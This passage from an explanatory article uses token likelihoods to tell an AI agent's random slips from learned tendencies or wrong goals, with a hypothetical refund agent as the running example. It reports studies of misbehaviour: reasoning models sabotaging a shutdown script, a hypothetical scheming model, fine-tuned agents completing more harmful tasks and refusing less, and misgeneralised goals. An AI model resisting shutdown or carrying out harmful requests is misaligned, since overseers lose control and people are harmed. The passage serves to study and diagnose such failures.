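$$\log P(\beta) \approx \log P(\alpha^*) + (\beta - \alpha^*)\,s$$

Here $\alpha^*$ is the setting used for sampling, β is the setting whose failure rate we want to estimate, and $s$ is the slope. The slope is the rate at which a failing sample's log-probability changes with α, averaged over all the failing samples. It can be calculated from the two models' token probabilities, so one batch of samples is enough. If the slope were 1.7 (an invented figure), the 12.1% failure rate at α = 4.5 would imply a rate of about 1 in 95,000 for the fine-tuned model, 5.5 units away.

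Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly. With about 1,000 labelled samples, the method could estimate rates down to roughly 1 in 100,000, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of samples. The method assumes that the line stays straight between the amplified setting and the real model. The log-odds between two tokens change linearly with α, but the log of the failure rate for whole outputs does not have to, and in the main example it bends at higher settings.

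All these tests used short code completions. An agent would be harder to test this way because each amplified action changes what the tools return, so the shop would have to run the amplified agent against a copy of its payment system. Amplification would teach the shop little about the agent's habit of refunding the whole order, which is common enough to find by ordinary testing. It would be more useful for an error that fine-tuning introduced but that appears once in 10,000 conversations, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

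## Telling a random slip from a learned tendency

If the refund agent writes `250` instead of `25` and the wrong amount has an NLL of only 0.11, it is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The action was likely, so the agent would take it again.
2. The agent would take it again, so its training or its context favours it.
3. Its training or context favours it, so the agent is pursuing a wrong goal, such as pleasing customers at the shop's expense.

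The first step mostly holds. The second is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't show which of the two is responsible. The third needs evidence from other situations.

### Would the agent do it again?

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 similar conversations. It gives the wrong amount a probability of 0.90 in 20 of them and 0.05 in the other 980. (These figures are invented.) At temperature 1, the shop should expect about 18 habitual errors from the first group and 49 slips from the second, so most of the wrong refunds are slips. The shop couldn't tell the two kinds apart from a log of wrong refunds, but it could from their NLLs, which are 0.11 for the habitual errors and 3.0 for the slips.

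Random slips and learned tendencies also need different fixes. If `250` and `25` are the only options, halving the temperature cuts the chance of a random slip from 5% to 0.3%, but raises the chance of a learned error from 90% to 98.8%.

The prediction applies only to the same history, including any reasoning the agent has already written. To find out whether the error would recur in a new run, the shop has to sample the reasoning again.

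### Consistent and inconsistent error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked the same question about models in general: when they fail, do they fail the same way each time? For a question with target answer *y*, let *f* be the model's distribution over answers in one sample and $\bar f$ the normalised geometric mean of those distributions over many samples. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{CE}(y,f)\bigr]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(y \,\|\, \bar f)}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\bar f \,\|\, f)\bigr]}_{\text{variance}}$$

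CE is cross-entropy, which for a single correct answer is that answer's NLL, so the left side is an average reference-action NLL. Bias is the part of the error that remains when the samples are averaged, and variance is the part that changes from sample to sample. The main measure, error-incoherence, is total variance divided by total error over a set of questions. It is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and 1 if the average of its samples is correct and all the error comes from variation around it.

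The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, coding problems from SWE-bench, and questions about safety-related attitudes. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function.

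Errors grew less consistent as reasoning or action sequences got longer. Harder questions draw longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the samples for each science question at that question's median reasoning length, and the coding attempts at the median number of actions. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. Averaging several answers to a science question reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. Taking a vote among several runs of the refund agent would likewise remove many slips but not the habit.

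Among Qwen3 models, the errors of larger models were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the ratio doesn't measure how often a model errs, and that its name could make readers think of muddled reasoning. In the comments, the researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of their writing overstated the implications for alignment. They defended the result on length, and in a revised summary Hägele and colleagues call it their most robust finding.

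*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that even that result may reflect how multiple-choice questions are built rather than how models behave. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support any of them, so longer reasoning would come with more varied answers. The split at the median doesn't rule this out.

The most damaging reply concerns the measure itself. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that when each sample is a single chosen letter, the ratio for one question is close to

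$$\frac{1-\hat p_m}{1-\hat p_g}$$

where $\hat p_m$ is the share of samples with the model's most common answer and $\hat p_g$ the share with the correct one. For a refund agent that writes `250` 90% of the time and `25` 8% of the time, this is 0.10/0.92, or 0.11. If the agent wrote `25` 90% of the time instead, the two shares would be equal and the ratio would be 1.

That describes the errors fairly, since an agent that is usually right can only err by departing from its usual answer, but it describes the agent poorly, because the agent is equally steady in both cases. It also makes comparisons between models misleading. Suppose a small model answers ten questions, always giving the same wrong answer to five and getting the other five right 80% of the time. Its ratio of departures to total errors is 1.0/6.0, or 0.17. A larger model that is always wrong on one question and right 90% of the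 time on the other nine has a ratio of 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, although it departs from its usual answer slightly less often.

Graham and colleagues re-analysed the multiple-choice data for three model families with four other measures, including answer entropy and how often two samples disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, so the claim that larger models err less consistently on hard questions looks weak. The finding about reasoning length is more secure, because questions with long reasoning tend to be ones the model gets wrong, and more wrong majorities should lower the ratio.

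The ratio also can't show whether a model has a wrong goal. The researchers replied to RobertM that a model scheming towards a fixed outcome would show up as bias. That may be true, but a model that lacks a fact can show the same bias. DeepSeek, for example, gave the same wrong answer in all ten samples because it lacked a definition. And a model that deliberately did something harmful in one run out of a hundred would have a ratio of 1, because its most common action would be the right one.

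### Did the context make it likely?

An engineer can separate context from training by changing one and holding the other fixed. Changing the context is cheaper.

Graham and colleagues recount a well-known case in which Schlatter and colleagues told reasoning models to work through a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script. This resistance, which looks like self-preservation, largely disappeared when Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear in the prompt that accepting shutdown took priority over finishing the task. The sabotage may well have had a low NLL, but it depended on an ambiguity in the instructions.

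*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) varied the context more systematically. Twelve models played an analyst whose client asks whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody can know. Aggarwal counts any answer as a mistake.

| What the model saw | Share of cases answered |
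|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The rate of answering rose by 48 points between the first row and the third, while the stated probabilities' average distance from 50% rose only from 4.7 points to 7.7.

The information in the panel wasn't what mattered. In a further test on 24 cases, models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel, 37.6% with a full one, and 36.8% with a full panel in which every number came from a different date. The averages hide large differences between models. Three Claude models accounted for nearly all of the effect, four models never answered, and three nearly always did. (One of the four mostly produced output that the scoring program couldn't read.)

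This gap between belief and action depends partly on how acting is defined. Answering "53%" is almost the same as declining, yet Aggarwal counts it as acting. If only answers at least 15 points from 50% count, the rate with the full panel is 7.5% instead of 54.0%. Still, the answers scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 against 0.250, and events that models gave higher probabilities tended to happen less often.

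Aggarwal measured stated probabilities and choices, not token likelihoods. But in a follow-up, two OpenAI models answered every unknowable question that came with a full panel, so their choice to answer must usually have had a very low NLL. The likelihood of an action is separate from the agent's belief about the outcome.

The models could also recognise the problem. When Aggarwal told them to judge first whether the question was answerable, the rate of answering with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough lowered it only to 47.6%. These results are hard to reconcile with a settled goal of making market calls. A simpler explanation is that a page of indicators prompts the models to make a call, as analysts usually do.

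Training can change the same tendency. After Aggarwal fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, the model declined all 40 of the original share-price questions. But this change also depended on context. In one run of a variant of this training, the model answered all 48 unknowable questions when the format left no room for reasoning.

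### Did training make it likely?

The harder case here is an agent that becomes more dangerous after training on harmless examples. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary demonstrations of web browsing or writing code to complete tasks. They gave the agents harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and domain | Harmful tasks completed: before → after | Harmful tasks refused: before → after |
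|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

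Every agent completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning. In the web domain, two of the three models also refused slightly more often than before, although Hahm and colleagues describe the change as a loss of safety in which refusals consistently fall. In seven of the eight rows, completions rose by more than refusals fell, so much of the increase must come from tasks that the original model neither refused nor finished. For Qwen on the web, the share of tasks neither refused nor finished dropped from 83% to 30%. Fine-tuning probably taught it to operate a browser, which helps with both harmful and harmless tasks.

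(The web figures come from 63 tasks, and they aren't stable. Another table in the paper gives the fine-tuned Llama web agent a completion rate of 76.2% and no refusals at all.)

Likelihoods could help explain why refusals fell in the cases where they did, but Hahm and colleagues didn't compute the NLL of any action. They show only the probabilities of the first three response tokens for harmful web tasks. Before fine-tuning, every refusal by the Llama web agent began with "I cannot". Afterwards, words that begin carrying out the task were much more probable.

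Two further experiments suggest that the fine-tuned Llama agent had learned how to start a response rather than what to aim for. Every demonstration in its training data opened with an action, and the agent had come to do the same. Forcing it to begin with "I can't" made it refuse every harmful web task, though its success rate on ordinary web tasks also fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. A probe on its hidden states still responded to words such as "hacking tools", which suggests that the agent still detected the harm.

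Teacher forcing can test this reading directly. An engineer would score "I cannot" as a response to both harmful and harmless requests, under the original and fine-tuned models. If the phrase's log-likelihood fell by a similar amount on both kinds of request after fine-tuning, the agent has acquired a general habit of acting. A much larger fall on harmful requests would be more worrying.

The cause may not be visible in the training data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes agents fine-tuned on synthetic trajectories from a model instructed to behave adversarially. Removing the harmful actions from those trajectories didn't remove the agents' misalignment. Scores on general safety tests fell by about the same amount for all the fine-tuned models, including one trained on an ordinary tool-use dataset, but the models differed in how they misbehaved as agents. A company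 that finds a bad action has become more likely could therefore search its training conversations for that action and find nothing.

Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, can at least show when the change happened. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models fine-tuned on insecure code mastered that task before they began to misbehave on unrelated questions, so stopping early kept the skill and avoided most of the misbehavior. Measuring the bad action's likelihood at each checkpoint would show whether it rose as the model learned the task or only later.

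### Is the agent pursuing a wrong goal?

Even a bad action that training clearly caused can come from a habit, a false belief or a goal. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin always lay against a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, skilfully avoiding obstacles.

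The agent might have learned to head for the wall or to move right. Both tendencies would produce the same moves on the training levels, and likelihoods computed there could not distinguish them. So the researchers built levels where the agent could pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

To make the idea of a wrong goal precise, they used a test from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. The observer scores a trajectory τ under two mixtures. One contains agents, each of which seeks some reward *R*, and the other contains devices *d*, simple rules that map what the system observes to a move:

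$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The weights η are prior probabilities. These likelihoods come from the observer's models of behaviour, not from the system's own token probabilities, so the observer doesn't need access to its logits. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in a new environment while $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$. Bayes' rule then indicates which goal it seems to have:

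$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. Each possible goal was a single square, and each agent moved towards its goal with some random errors. A device's only input was the type of square ahead of it.

| Behaviour | NLL under agents | NLL under devices | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
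| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one route and wanders at random off it | 72 | 69 | 0.067 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second and third rows both describe failures, but the test clearly distinguishes them. The second policy competently heads for the wrong square, while the third is lost. However, the researchers scripted all four behaviours, so the table shows that the definition works on clear cases but not that it can classify a trained system.

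The result also depends on which devices the observer allows. A richer kind of device is a table that lists one move for every square, with all tables equally likely beforehand. A path across twelve new squares then has an NLL of 12 log 4, or 16.6 nats, under devices. Under agents, the NLL is about 6 nats, which is the amount needed to pick out one goal among 400, if we ignore random errors and ties between equally short routes. Neither figure changes if the system repeats the same path a hundred times, because the table already lists those moves. A path from a new starting point to the same goal can add as much as 16.6 nats to the NLL under devices, but it adds nothing under agents.

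A low NLL on a repeated bad action therefore can't show that the agent has a goal. If the agent issues the same wrong refund a hundred times, those refunds are no better evidence of a goal than the first one alone.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals and that the sums soon become intractable in larger environments. There seems to be no published use of the test on a language model. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes a related approach beyond small gridworlds, but most work on language models addresses a different question. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts a language model agent in a gridworld and checks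 whether its behaviour persists when the grid changes but the task stays equally hard. These two studies start from a known goal, whereas the shop would have to discover an unknown one.

Testing a model in other situations can also cast doubt on a goal or persona that seemed obvious. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on several narrow datasets that earlier researchers had used to make models misaligned. They trained one model on harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked who it was, it often answered as Hitler, but it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" A model playing a character would answer the two questions differently, so this one seems to have learned an association rather than a persona.

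They also asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each, and had a judge model sort the answers into incompatible positions. The questions were short and either high-stakes or clear-cut, to exclude disagreement caused by ambiguity or indifference. Commercial chat models averaged 0.06 nats of entropy, or about 1.06 positions per question. The model fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 positions. It had also lost 16 points on a school maths test, so general damage may explain part of its higher entropy. Even so, a model can learn a measurable tendency towards bad answers that share no single aim.

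For the refund agent, the shop can write down several explanations and look for orders on which they disagree:

| Explanation | Order A17 | A17 with the total missing from the lookup | Two 25-dollar items, 20 dollars paid after a voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the order total | 250 | Some other amount | 20 |
| Believes one broken item cancels the order | 250 | 250, by adding up the items | 20 |
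| Tries to give customers as much as it can | 250 | 250 | 50 |

All three explanations predict `250` on the original order, so its low NLL supports them equally. The shop can use teacher forcing to score each amount on the other two orders, with fresh reasoning each time and without sending any money. If `50` became likely on the voucher order, that would support a generous goal, but it would also support a rule of adding up the list prices. The shop would need another order to distinguish between them.
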